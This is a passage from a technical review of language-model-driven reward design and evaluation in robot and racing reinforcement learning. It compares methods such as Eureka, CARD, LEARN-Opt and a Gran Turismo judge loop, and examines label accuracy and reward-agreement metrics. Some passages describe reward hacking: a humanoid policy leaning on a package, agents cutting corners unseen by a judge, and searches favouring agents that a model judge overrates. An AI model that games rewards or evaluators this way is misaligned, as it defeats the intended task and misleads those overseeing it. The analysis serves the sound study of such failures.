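In this comparison, each *Eureka* candidate trained for only 5 epochs before receiving a success rate, although Zeng and colleagues observed that visible progress on these tasks often takes hundreds or thousands of epochs. On the door and the scissors, nearly all candidates probably scored close to zero, so the search had no basis for choosing among them. *Eureka* then continued to the limit of 50 rounds, which inflated its token count. On the cabinet, where both methods succeeded, self-alignment did use only about a quarter as many tokens as *Eureka*. But the door and scissors results are weak evidence of how *Eureka* would do if its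 candidates trained for a normal number of epochs.

### What zero disagreement proves

Zeng and colleagues' central assumption, which they state openly, is that GPT-4 understands the task and so gives the same ranking as a person who is optimising the ground-truth reward. Zeng and Xu (2023) made the same assumption in an earlier version of the method, in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*.

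Counting disagreements can't test this assumption, because the count compares the reward with GPT-4's rankings and doesn't involve F. A count of zero shows only that GPT-4's reward is consistent with its own rankings. If GPT-4 had preferred A in the example, the original $w = 0.5$ would have produced no disagreement, and the arm would have kept holding the handle of a closed drawer. The adjustment step exists because a policy can be useless even when the count is zero.

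For the cube task, Zeng and colleagues plotted the number of disagreements alongside the success rate and the expert-written reward. Disagreements fell quickly, jumped whenever the policy learned a new part of the task, and settled near zero. This is encouraging, but because the policy learned the task successfully, the plot cannot show what happens when GPT-4 misinterprets a task.

The paper gives two examples of wrong rankings but no accuracy rate. In one, the hand was still reaching for a drawer in all five attempts, and GPT-4 ranked the attempt with the closest hand, at a distance of 0.0168, fourth. It ordered the other four correctly, so 3 of the 10 pairs were wrong. Mistakes like this mostly involve small numerical differences. If they are random, the Bradley-Terry fit can tolerate many of them.

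The other mistake is more harmful. When the task was to "open the cabinet drawer", GPT-4 treated opening as either done or not done, and ranked the opened drawers by how well the hand lined up with them. It put the drawer that had moved least (0.0088) first and the one that had moved furthest (0.0651) last. Refitting the reward to rankings like this would tend to reduce the weight on pulling, and the number of disagreements could still fall to zero.

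Zeng and colleagues found that adding "as much as possible" to the description fixed the problem. They could make this fix because they already knew the right order. The ranking prompt also includes a worked example about a drawer, in which pulling ranks above reaching and a longer pull ranks above a shorter one. Opening a drawer is one of the test tasks, so GPT-4 did not have to work out the order for that task itself.

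GPT-4 also sees only the final state of each attempt it ranks, because a list of values from hundreds of steps would dilute the useful information. Zeng and colleagues accept that this rules out tasks where the path matters, such as walking in an S shape. It is also a problem for ordinary tasks, since an arm that hits the cabinet on its way to the handle can finish in the same state as one that does not.

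Moreover, the text lists only quantities that the reward already uses, so anything GPT-4 leaves out of the reward is also missing from the text it uses to rank the attempts. The example reward for pushing a chair has terms for reaching the chair, moving it to the target and avoiding collisions, but none for keeping it upright. GPT-4 could rank a chair lying on its side at the target above an upright one slightly further away. Refitting could not correct this, because no weight applies to tipping over.

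### How accurate the model's comparisons are

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures the accuracy of a language model's rankings, which Zeng and colleagues assumed. In the paper's system, RL-SaLLM-F, GPT-4o-mini compares pairs of short trajectory segments from Meta-World, another benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. A neural network learns a reward from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model. Tu and colleagues measure accuracy by comparing GPT-4o-mini's labels with those of a scripted teacher, a program that always picks the segment with the higher total under the benchmark's predefined reward.

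On a button-pressing task, a basic version of the system agreed with the scripted teacher on only 58.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and the policy remained poor. Many of the pairs had no obvious right answer, a problem Tu and colleagues call query ambiguity. In one pair, the first arm drifted upwards, the second drifted backwards and to the left, and neither got near the button.

Two changes to the system raised agreement to 72.3%. First, the system asks about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and discards the pair if the answers conflict. This alone raised agreement to 64.8%. Second, GPT-4o-mini writes an imagined trajectory that should be better than the preferred one, and the system adds the two as a new comparison. The imagined movement need not be physically possible, because it is used only to train the reward.

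The second increase occurred because the policy's attempts became more varied and easier to tell apart as it improved, not because the labeller got better. Label accuracy therefore depends on the pairs as well as on the language model, and accuracy measured at one stage of training may not hold at another.

Across four tasks, agreement was between 65% and 72%, and the system discarded between 34% and 38% of pairs. The agreement figures presumably exclude the discarded pairs. If we count those pairs as agreeing half the time, agreement on the button task drops from 72% to about 64%.

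Even so, on eight tasks the policies did about as well overall as those trained on the scripted teacher's labels, although they learned more slowly on some. Labels that are right only 70% of the time can be enough if the errors are spread evenly. Suppose a model ranks B higher in 70% of pairs like A and B from the drawer example. The best-fitting $w$ is then about 3.1, which still puts B ahead. If the model is usually wrong about this kind of pair and ranks B higher in only 40%, the best fit is about 0.3, and the reward favours holding the handle. This can happen even when average accuracy is high, because the model may be right about nearly everything else.

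Some evidence suggests that random errors are not the main problem. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a test of a similar system, in which a model compares images, using a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels. Performance improved only slightly, which suggests that ambiguous pairs did more damage than noisy labels.

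The scripted teacher can also be wrong about the task. On the button task, the reward learned from GPT-4o-mini resembled the predefined reward less closely than the one learned from the scripted teacher, but led to a higher success rate. *VLP* (2025) reports a similar result for a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Policies trained on its labels matched and sometimes beat those trained on scripted labels, possibly because the predefined rewards for three of the tasks are inaccurate. Some of the roughly 30% of labels counted as errors may therefore be reasonable judgements.

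Arithmetic mistakes are probably the easiest to fix. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), several Qwen2.5 models did badly at comparing paths through a simple grid, mainly because they could not count how often each path visited the goal. GPT-4.1 wrote a short Python program to count the visits and labelled all 100 test pairs correctly. The same approach would have ranked the hand at 0.0168 first. It would not have helped with the ambiguous drawer instruction, because a program for measuring alignment can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing.

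Comparisons of images remain less reliable. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several vision-language models on 100 image pairs per task. Gemini-2.0-Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task. Smaller open models did better on particular tasks, such as milking a cow in Minecraft, where they reached 90%, but were less consistent overall. The test was meant to find the most suitable labeller. That is sensible, but it requires reference labels, so a system that chooses its labeller this way has already used an oracle.

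Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R\**, try to make the labels more reliable by voting. A language model writes five programs, called critics, that compare pairs of trajectory segments, and the system refits the reward's parameters only to pairs on which at least three critics agree. If every critic must choose one segment, at least three will always agree, so the rule filters out pairs only when critics can declare a tie. If five critics were each right 70% of the time and made errors independently, the majority would be right 84% of the time. Critics written by the same language model probably share some mistakes, which would make the gain smaller. *R\** beat *Eureka* on eight robot tasks, but that result doesn't measure how accurate the votes were.

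The damage from bad labels also depends on what else the policy learns from. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested this by replacing the model's labels with labels of a chosen accuracy. When accuracy was below 50%, the learned signal steered the robot away from the goal. The policies still learned the task, even when every label was wrong, because the system kept the sparse true reward and added the learned signal in a form that does not change which policy is best. Self-alignment lacks this protection because its policy trains only on the fitted reward.

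### Where the success labels come from

The success-rate checks let some oracle information into self-alignment. Each check shows only whether the policy is doing well enough, but a chair policy trained for 8 million steps can receive up to 800 checks. Zeng and Xu's earlier version depended less on the oracle because it triggered the adjustment when the language model found no successful attempt.

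The success signal has a larger role in CARD, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, built to avoid training a policy on every revised reward. CARD trains a policy on the first reward and collects 100 trajectories. When GPT-4 revises the reward, the system recalculates the scores of the stored trajectories and checks whether successful attempts score higher than failed ones. Sun and colleagues call this trajectory preference evaluation. In its strict form, a reward passes if

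$$\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^+} \bar{R}(\tau) > \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^-} \bar{R}(\tau)$$

where $\mathcal{T}^+$ and $\mathcal{T}^-$ are the successful and failed trajectories and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward per step. The average matters because an attempt often ends as soon as it succeeds, so a failed attempt has more steps in which to collect reward. In practice, CARD accepts a reward if it gets more than 80% of the comparisons right. A reward that fails goes back to GPT-4 with an example of the problem, and no policy trains on it.

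In one such example, the robot has to lift a cube. A successful attempt averaged a reward of −1.64 per step and a failed one −0.17, because the failed attempt kept earning reward for gripping the cube without lifting it. GPT-4 raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10 and halved two penalties. The averages became −0.82 and −0.08, so the failed attempt still scored higher.

CARD revised each reward twice in its main experiments, so this reward would have been its final one even though it failed the test. Sun and colleagues report that CARD matched or beat the rival methods on every task, including this one. If the example is typical, a reward can fail the test and still train a good policy.

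CARD roughly matched or beat the expert-written reward on 10 of 12 tasks, and clearly beat it on 3. It used about 2% of *Eureka*'s tokens. On two tasks, a third round of revision made the policy considerably worse.

Sun and colleagues write that the test needs no ground-truth reward, but it does require a record of which attempts succeeded. CARD records a success flag for each attempt. Neither a person nor a language model provides this flag, so it must come from the simulator's own success test. CARD therefore still depends on F, although it doesn't use the expert-written reward. Some of its instructions to GPT-4 even describe F in words. For the cabinet door, they define the task as finished when the door's joint passes a target value.

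Outside a simulator, a model might have to supply the success labels. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a vision-language model fine-tuned to recognise completed robot tasks was right 69.38% of the time, compared with 69.23% without fine-tuning. Suppose CARD used labels of that quality, half of the attempts had really succeeded, and the labelling errors were random. Even a perfect reward, which scored every real success above every real failure, would appear to get only about 69% of the comparisons right. That is below the 80% threshold, so CARD would send the reward back for revision.

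## Letting the model devise the success measure or judge the trained agents

Self-alignment and CARD both rely on the simulator to determine whether an attempt succeeded. On a task with no success test, the loop needs another way to tell which trained policy is best. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, by Franklin Cardenoso and Wouter Caarls, describes a system in which language models write the missing metric as code. In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Eureka*) have a vision-language model compare the trained agents instead. Both groups kept human-defined measures out of the search and used them in the final test, so we can see whether the substitution hurt performance.

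### A metric written by the language model

Cardenoso and Caarls's system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a plain-English description of the robot and the task, without the simulator's code. A language model writes eight rewards. The system trains a policy on each and records the trained policies' states and actions in a table with named columns.

The system then builds "analysers". One language-model agent, the planner, proposes a measure of good behaviour, such as average forward speed for a running robot. Another agent, the coder, turns the proposal into a Python function and writes a second function that ranks the candidates by the result. LEARN-Opt builds three analysers this way. Each votes for one candidate, and the majority decides. Each round's winner seeds the next batch of rewards, as in *Eureka*, for five rounds in all.

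LEARN-Opt builds the analysers only once, from the first batch of policies. This saves computation in later rounds, but an analyser with a poor metric keeps voting for the whole run. Like the critics in *R\**, the three analysers come from one language model and may share its mistakes.

Cardenoso and Caarls tested the system on five tasks in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, using the small, cheap model GPT-4.1-nano. They ran the search ten times per task, then trained policies on each run's final reward with four new random seeds. They scored these policies with metrics they had defined themselves and withheld from the search. The last column of the table comes from a variant that used those metrics in its search.

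| Task and human metric | Expert-written reward | Best of ten runs | Average run | Average run, human metrics in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 3.40 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 8.07 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 5.42 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
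| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The best of the ten runs beat the expert-written reward on four of the five tasks, but the average run fell short on all five. *Eureka* used the human metrics throughout, and its average run also fell short on every task, so invented metrics can't be the only reason for the shortfall.

### What the best of ten runs hides

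The "best of ten" column still depends on the oracle, because someone has to score all ten final rewards with the human metric to find the best one. For a user who has no metric, the average run is the better guide.

The comparison also gives LEARN-Opt ten chances and the expert-written reward only one. Each score in the table is an average over four training runs. If the expert-written reward had been entered ten times, its highest average would probably have been about 1.5 standard errors above the mean by luck. Using the spread that Cardenoso and Caarls report, that would be roughly 7.6 on the ant and 0.63 on the cabinet. LEARN-Opt's 8.07 on the ant is still better, but its 0.52 on the cabinet is not, nor, by the same rough estimate, is its 0.39 on the quadcopter.

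The variant with human metrics gives a cleaner measure of how much performance drops when the model has to invent its own metric, because the rest of the system stays the same. On the ant, using the same random seed as the search, the average final speed was 8.12 with the human metric and 6.27 without it. The best runs were much closer, at 8.77 and 8.33. The human metric mostly improved reliability, with a standard deviation across the ten runs of 0.42, compared with 2.40 without it. Given the average, standard deviation and maximum of the runs without the human metric, at least one of them must have ended at a speed below 3.8.

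The effect was also large on the quadcopter, where the average distance from the target was 0.35 with the human metric and 0.64 without. The human metric made almost no difference on the cabinet (0.38 against 0.36), where the harder part was apparently writing a workable reward at all.

These scores are better than the ones in the table because every policy in the search trains with the same random seed, so the search selects rewards that happen to work well with that seed. With new seeds, the average ant speed fell from 6.27 to 5.30. It also fell when the loop had the human metric, from 8.12 to 7.01, so the invented metric is not needed to explain the drop. Someone who needs only one good policy can keep the one from the search. Someone who wants to reuse the reward should go by the scores on new seeds, or train each candidate on several seeds during the search, which takes several times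 as much compute.

The human metrics also influenced LEARN-Opt's settings. To decide how many analysers to use, Cardenoso and Caarls took 150 sets of trained candidates from the ant, humanoid and cabinet tasks and checked how often the analysers chose the same winner as the human metric. *Eureka* lacked this kind of direct test of judgement. Agreement improved as analysers were added, up to about three, but fell when each analyser was asked for more than one metric. The main experiments use three analysers with one metric each, so the human metrics helped to tune the system on three of the five tasks it was tested on.

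A metric is also easy to invent for these tasks. The description of the pole task states that upright means a pole angle of zero, and the human metric is the squared distance from zero. For the other four tasks, a line or two of code can also compute a sensible measure from the quantities in the description. A language model would have more to work out in a task like pouring from a kettle, where even *Eureka*'s human-written test did not measure the pouring.

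### Racing agents compared in pairs

Ma and colleagues chose an objective that is much harder to measure. They asked for an agent that wins races in the game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship. They compared it with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward that experts refined over a long period.

In each round, GPT-4o writes ten rewards. A filter keeps the five that best fit the judgements from earlier rounds, although it has too few judgements to be of much use. An agent trains on each of the five rewards, and GPT-4.1 then compares the agents in all ten pairs.

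A full evaluation race lasts 10 to 30 minutes, which is too long for the model to process, so it gets only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner. The system cuts this footage into 15-second clips and adds the game's data for each frame. GPT-4.1 describes matching clips of the two agents side by side. A language model then reads all the descriptions and names the better agent, with no ties allowed. A Bradley-Terry ranking turns the ten verdicts into a winner.

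One of the researchers watches the winning agent and writes comments on its driving. The comments go into the prompt for the next round, together with the winning reward and a record of its training. After four rounds, the researchers use the final reward to train an agent in a full-length run.

To test the judge, Ma and colleagues randomly chose ten rounds from these runs, which gave 100 pairs of agents. Ten people who knew the game watched videos of 20 to 30 pairs each and picked the better agent without knowing the model's choice. Each pair received labels from at least two people.

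People agreed with each other 78.54% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74.14% of the time when it had both game data and video. Its agreement was 71.48% with game data alone and 62.96% with video alone, so most of its accuracy came from the game data. The people had only video. With the same kind of evidence, the model beat the 50% expected from guessing by less than half as much as they did.

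Ma and colleagues treat agreement between people as an upper limit for the model, which makes the gap look very small. But people make mistakes too. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that all the people are equally accurate, and that everyone's errors are independent. The disagreement formula from the discussion of faulty oracles then implies that a person is wrong on about 12% of pairs and the model on about 18%. By this estimate, the model makes about 50% more errors than a person, but it is still accurate enough to help choose among five agents.

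### Human comments against the model's own

In the most informative experiment, Ma and colleagues ran the full system ten times with human comments, then ten more times with a language model's summary of the agent's driving in their place. They also ran a simpler version, modelled on *Text2Reward*, in which a person comments on a single agent per round and there is no model judge.

| Version | Agents trained per round | Model picks the best agent | Source of comments | Final agents within the conduct limits | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
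|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | Yes | Person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| *Text2Reward* version | 1 | No | Person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human comments | 5 | Yes | Language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

If the source of the comments made no difference, a split as lopsided as 10 to 3 would occur only about three times in a thousand. The difference between 10 and 8 could easily be chance. Human comments alone kept more agents within the limits than the model judge alone, even though the judge had five agents to choose from each round. The human had to provide only one set of comments per round.

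The version without human comments could still produce a fast, clean agent. Its best agent finished an average of 320 metres behind the leader, about the same as GT Sophy's 318. The best agent from the full system finished 243 metres behind.

The conduct limits cover the time an agent spends touching other cars and the time it spends off the course. To set them, Ma and colleagues trained GT Sophy five times and took the highest value of each measure among the five agents. A new agent that exceeds these values counts as finishing last, whatever its real position.

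This procedure favours GT Sophy, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. GT Sophy's worst results define the limits, so none of its five agents can fail, but any new agent can. The comparison of finishing positions therefore probably understates how well the new agents do against GT Sophy. This bias doesn't explain the gap between 10 and 3, because all three versions faced the same limits.

Contact time is also only a rough measure of sportsmanship, because it counts against an agent even when another car causes the collision. GT Sophy's reward is subtler and includes a penalty based on an estimate of who was at fault.

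### Why a good judge did not stop the drift

Without human comments, the performance of the trained agents also tended to diverge over the four rounds, even though the judge had agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. Ma and colleagues measured that agreement only in runs where a person was commenting. The judge may have been less accurate in the runs without comments, since agents that drift away from sensible driving could behave in ways that are harder to compare.

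Even a perfect judge of pairs might not have prevented the problem, because picking the better of two agents doesn't show whether either is acceptable. If all five agents in a round push other cars off the track, ten correct comparisons will still select one of them, and the next round will build on its reward. A person who watches that agent can say that the pushing has to stop. This weakness follows from the design, but whether it caused the seven failures is unknown.

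The prompt also put the model's comments at a disadvantage by telling the model to stay objective and not to say whether any behaviour was good or bad. A person could write that the agent takes unfair shortcuts and should be penalised for them, while the model was supposed to report only that the agent left the track. GPT-4o then had to infer that this was a fault and how serious it was. So the experiment compared a person's criticism with a model's neutral summary, and a model allowed to criticise might have done better than 3 out of 10. The person was also one of the researchers and would have known what the study counted as good driving.

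Two other explanations are possible. The judge never saw most of the race, so an agent that drove cleanly for three minutes and then began cutting corners would have looked fine. The search may also have favoured agents that the judge overrated. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports this pattern in loops that rewrite prompts. The effect was probably modest here, because the search had only five agents to choose from in each round.

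Some fairly simple experiments could distinguish between these explanations. People could label pairs of agents from the failed runs, which would show whether the judge had become less accurate. Repeating the runs with a model asked to find faults would show how much the neutral wording mattered.

### Newer loops with a model as critic

Two systems from 2026 let the model criticise the trained agents. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) splits each instruction into subtasks. A vision-language model scores every subtask from video and explains what went wrong. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise it.

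In one task, a humanoid has to push a package to a target with its hands. It soon learned to succeed by leaning its torso against the package. The model identified this, and the revised reward counted forward movement only while both hands touched the package. Over five rounds, the policy's alignment score, a rating of how well it followed the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for *Eureka*'s policy.

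Across four tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids, the system's average alignment was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for *Eureka*, and its success rate was slightly lower. But the alignment scores were GPT-4.1's judgments based on videos, and GPT-5 had also guided the search using videos. If the two models overlook the same faults, the scores are too high. An ablation provides better evidence, because adding the visual analysis raised the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83, and the simulator measured that rate without a model's judgment.

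*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which tests eight methods on 21 robot tasks, has the most closely matched comparison of loops with and without an oracle. Two of its methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, are identical except for how they rank candidates. ERA-S uses the reward supplied with the benchmark, or the success test where there is one. ERA-U uses ratings from Claude Opus 5, based on 20 frames of each attempt and some numerical data. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, ahead of *Eureka* and *RF-Agent*, both of which had access to the benchmark's signal.

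The researchers used task success to develop ERA-U, comparing 24 configurations on four of the tasks. The order of the top two stayed the same when they excluded those four tasks, and when they excluded all seven tasks involved in development. This is much stronger evidence than LEARN-Opt's best of ten, because nobody needed the oracle to choose among finished runs on the remaining tasks.

The model's ratings were least accurate for the best policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average for high-scoring policies, nearly twice as much as for weaker ones. Human ratings were off by about 0.23 at every level. A loop that relies on the model's ratings may therefore distinguish candidates less reliably as they improve, which could limit how good they get.

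Some failures are hard for anyone to see on video. Human ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient, partly because success there depends on how hard the robot presses. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pushed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The sample is small, and two of the researchers did all the rating. Still, the result supports giving the judge measurements such as force and speed, as Ma and colleagues did with the game data.

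Giving the judge measurements doesn't always solve the problem, though. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model to criticise trained policies and guide the next reward, with no person involved in the search. Three other models graded the final policies using videos from three angles and facts from the simulator. One task was to make a four-legged robot trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together. The models gave *ROOT*'s policy 4.67 out of 5 and a rival policy 4.61, but a score computed from the simulator's record was 86.8% for *ROOT*'s policy and 9.8% for the rival. A third policy received 3.94 from the models and scored 0.0% on the simulator-based measure.

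The simulator's score multiplies survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a robot that trots well at the wrong speed can still score close to zero. But the instruction asked for a steady forward speed, and the models could check this against facts from the simulator. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings alone cannot establish correct coordination. They also asked people to compare policies on three other gaits, and people preferred *ROOT*'s in 51% to 63% of comparisons. At the low end, this lead is much narrower than the models' average scores of 4.14 and 3.56 might suggest.

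## Measuring agreement between the learned reward and the oracle

Researchers can use an oracle to check the learned reward as well as to score trained policies. They check the reward in several ways, which support very different conclusions. Comparing the learned reward with an expert-written one is easy but gives the weakest evidence. Training a policy on the learned reward and then scoring that policy with the oracle gives the strongest evidence, but it takes a lot of compute and still misses some faults.

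### Likeness to an expert-written reward

In the *Eureka* experiments, Ma and colleagues collected every transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) from a training run. They computed GPT-4's reward and the expert-written reward for each transition, then took the Pearson correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 when the values lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend.

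Most of the rewards that outperformed the expert's reward correlated only weakly with it, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that expert rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for rewards that are different and better. That is plausible, but hard tasks also involve more quantities that a reward could use, so two rewards would probably differ more even if neither was better.

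A low correlation can come from a good idea about how to teach the task or from a mistake in the code. Like the cabinet reward, whose correlation was −0.30, a reward for turning an object in a robot hand outperformed the expert reward despite a negative correlation of −0.26. Its gain over training on the success test alone was 1.45 times the expert reward's gain, but its code has a bug. The rotation term is $e^{-0.5q}$, where $q$ is the smaller of $c$ and $1-c$, and $c$ measures how well the object's orientation matches the target. At the target $c$ can be 1, and half a turn away it is 0. Both values give $q = 0$, so the term gives the same reward for the right orientation as for one that is 180 degrees off. The policy probably learned mostly from the success bonus that the researchers added on this task.

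In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues measured how closely each generated reward correlated with GT Sophy's, then compared this with the finishing position of the agent trained on it. The correlation between reward similarity and finishing position was −0.177. A lower position number is better, so rewards more similar to GT Sophy's did very slightly better, but similarity accounts for only about 3% of the variation in position.

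They also adjusted the weights in each generated reward to match GT Sophy's reward as closely as possible. This raised the correlations, but clear differences remained. When they instead adjusted the weights to match the best generated reward, the average correlation was close to 1. Apparently, the language model had kept writing much the same terms with different weights.

### Potential-based shaping

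Some differences between rewards have no effect on which policy is best. The standard example is potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each potential enters the sum when the agent arrives in a state and leaves it again one step later. Over an endless trajectory, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

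$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent has no control over where it starts, so the best policy stays the same.

Suppose that opening a drawer earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and that nothing else earns a reward. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the potential be 10 while the hand is on the handle and 0 otherwise.

| Behaviour | Original reward at each step | Shaped reward at each step | Original return | Shaped return |
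|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the handle, then open the drawer | 0, 1 | 9, −9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reach the handle and hold it forever | 0, 0, 0, … | 9, −1, −1, … | 0 | 0 |

Over the two steps of the successful attempt, the rewards have a correlation of −1 but give identical returns. *Eureka* also correlates rewards step by step, so even a strongly negative correlation may reflect only shaping.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that shaping is the only kind of added term that leaves the best policy unchanged for every reward and environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

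The cancellation can fail with recorded attempts because they have finite length. If the experimenter cuts off the holding attempt after ten steps, its shaped return is 3.49 instead of 0, because the potential of the last state has not cancelled. Opening the drawer returns only 0.9, so the recorded returns wrongly rank holding above opening. Setting the potential to zero at the final step fixes this.

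Comparing attempts from different starting states causes a similar problem, because shaping subtracts a different $\Phi(s_0)$ from each. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two sets of endless trajectories only if both have the same distribution of starting states. Someone who ranks recorded attempts by return should therefore compare attempts that share a starting state.

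### Correlation between return and success

A more direct check is whether successful attempts earn higher returns than failed ones. Two Stanford students used this check in a small project with a simulated robot arm. GPT-4o wrote a reward for each of two tasks, either in a single draft or over several rounds in the style of *Eureka*. The students then ran each trained policy for 100 attempts and computed the Pearson correlation between return and success.

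In one task, the arm has to slide an object to a target. The single-draft reward penalised distance from the target and large actions but gave no bonus for success, so a near miss could receive almost as much reward as a success. Return correlated with success at only 0.28, and the policy succeeded 14% of the time. Refinement raised the correlation to 0.87 and the success rate to 64%.

The students also tried three changes meant to prevent reward hacking or unsafe movement. One version used the lowest of three generated rewards at each step. Another penalised the policy for straying from a reference policy trained on the sparse success reward. The last subtracted penalties for large or jerky movements and other rough handling.

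| Version | Pick and place: success | Pick and place: correlation | Slide: success | Slide: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 37% | 0.88 | 14% | 0.28 |
| Refined | 52% | 0.96 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Lowest of three rewards | 4% | 0.97 | 52% | 0.79 |
| Weak pull towards the reference policy | 93% | 0.72 | 58% | 0.87 |
| Penalties for rough movement | 3% | 0.99 | 62% | 0.82 |

On the pick-and-place task, the reward with movement penalties correlated almost perfectly with success, but the policy trained on it failed 97% of the time. The few successes earned much more than the failures, but the penalties apparently discouraged the grasping and lifting that lead to success. The most successful of the five policies was trained on the reward with the lowest correlation.

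The correlation also depends on the policy that produced the attempts. When the students strengthened the pull towards the reference policy, apparently without changing the reward, the correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.97 and then 0.99, while the success rate fell from 93% to 17% and then 4%. One likely reason is that when nearly every attempt succeeds, much of the variation in return is between quick and slow successes, which the success test treats as equal. Comparing rewards fairly therefore requires scoring the same attempts with each one.

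The safety results were mixed. On the slide task, the movement penalties cut the share of overly large actions from 11.9% to 2.9% with almost no loss of success, but penalties ten times as strong reduced success to zero. On pick and place, the pull towards the reference policy raised success from 52% to 93% but also more than doubled the share of jerky movements. These figures come from only two tasks, and a correlation of 0.99 rests on about three successes, so they illustrate possible outcomes without showing how common they are.

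### Rank agreement over trajectories

Unlike a success test, a ranking can also tell failed attempts apart. Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares an oracle's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by learned return. The oracle can be a person, and doesn't have to supply any numbers. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

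$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the learned reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the oracle. The coefficient ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, it equals twice the share of matching pairs, minus one, so the 74% agreement between the Gran Turismo judge and human viewers corresponds to about 0.48.

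Suppose an oracle gives four trajectories returns of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two learned rewards, X and Y, score the same trajectories.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Trajectory C | Trajectory D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle return | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Return under X | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Return under Y | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Each learned reward gets one of the six pairs wrong, so both have a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Their Pearson correlations with the oracle are also close, at 0.82 for X and 0.80 for Y. But X reverses the two worst trajectories and Y reverses the two best, so a learning algorithm that maximises X moves towards D, the oracle's highest-ranked trajectory, while one that maximises Y moves towards C. Neither measure gives extra weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking, where they affect optimisation most. The trajectory that the learned reward ranks first is therefore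 worth reporting alongside the coefficient.

If the oracle is a success test, ties can lower the coefficient even when the learned reward makes no mistakes. With two successes and two failures, the oracle leaves two of the six pairs tied. A learned reward that ranks both successes above both failures, with no ties of its own, then gets 4/√(4 × 6), or about 0.82. Leaving out the pairs that tie under the oracle raises the coefficient to 1.

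Muslimani and colleagues define the coefficient for probability distributions over trajectories as well as for single ones, so it can detect when a reward weighs risk incorrectly. In their example, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards put the three outcomes in a sensible order, so the coefficient for them would be 1. It drops to 0.67 when the comparison includes a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble's expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked. The penalty for a crash would have to exceed 90 to correct the order.

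### How many comparisons the coefficient needs

Muslimani and colleagues tested how many trajectories someone has to rank. They took 54 rewards for a small grid task and computed each one's coefficient from 1,200 trajectories, then from much smaller samples, 50 times for each sample size. The pair counts below assume that every trajectory is compared with every other.

| Trajectories | Pairs | Average correlation with the results from 1,200 |
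|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.98 |

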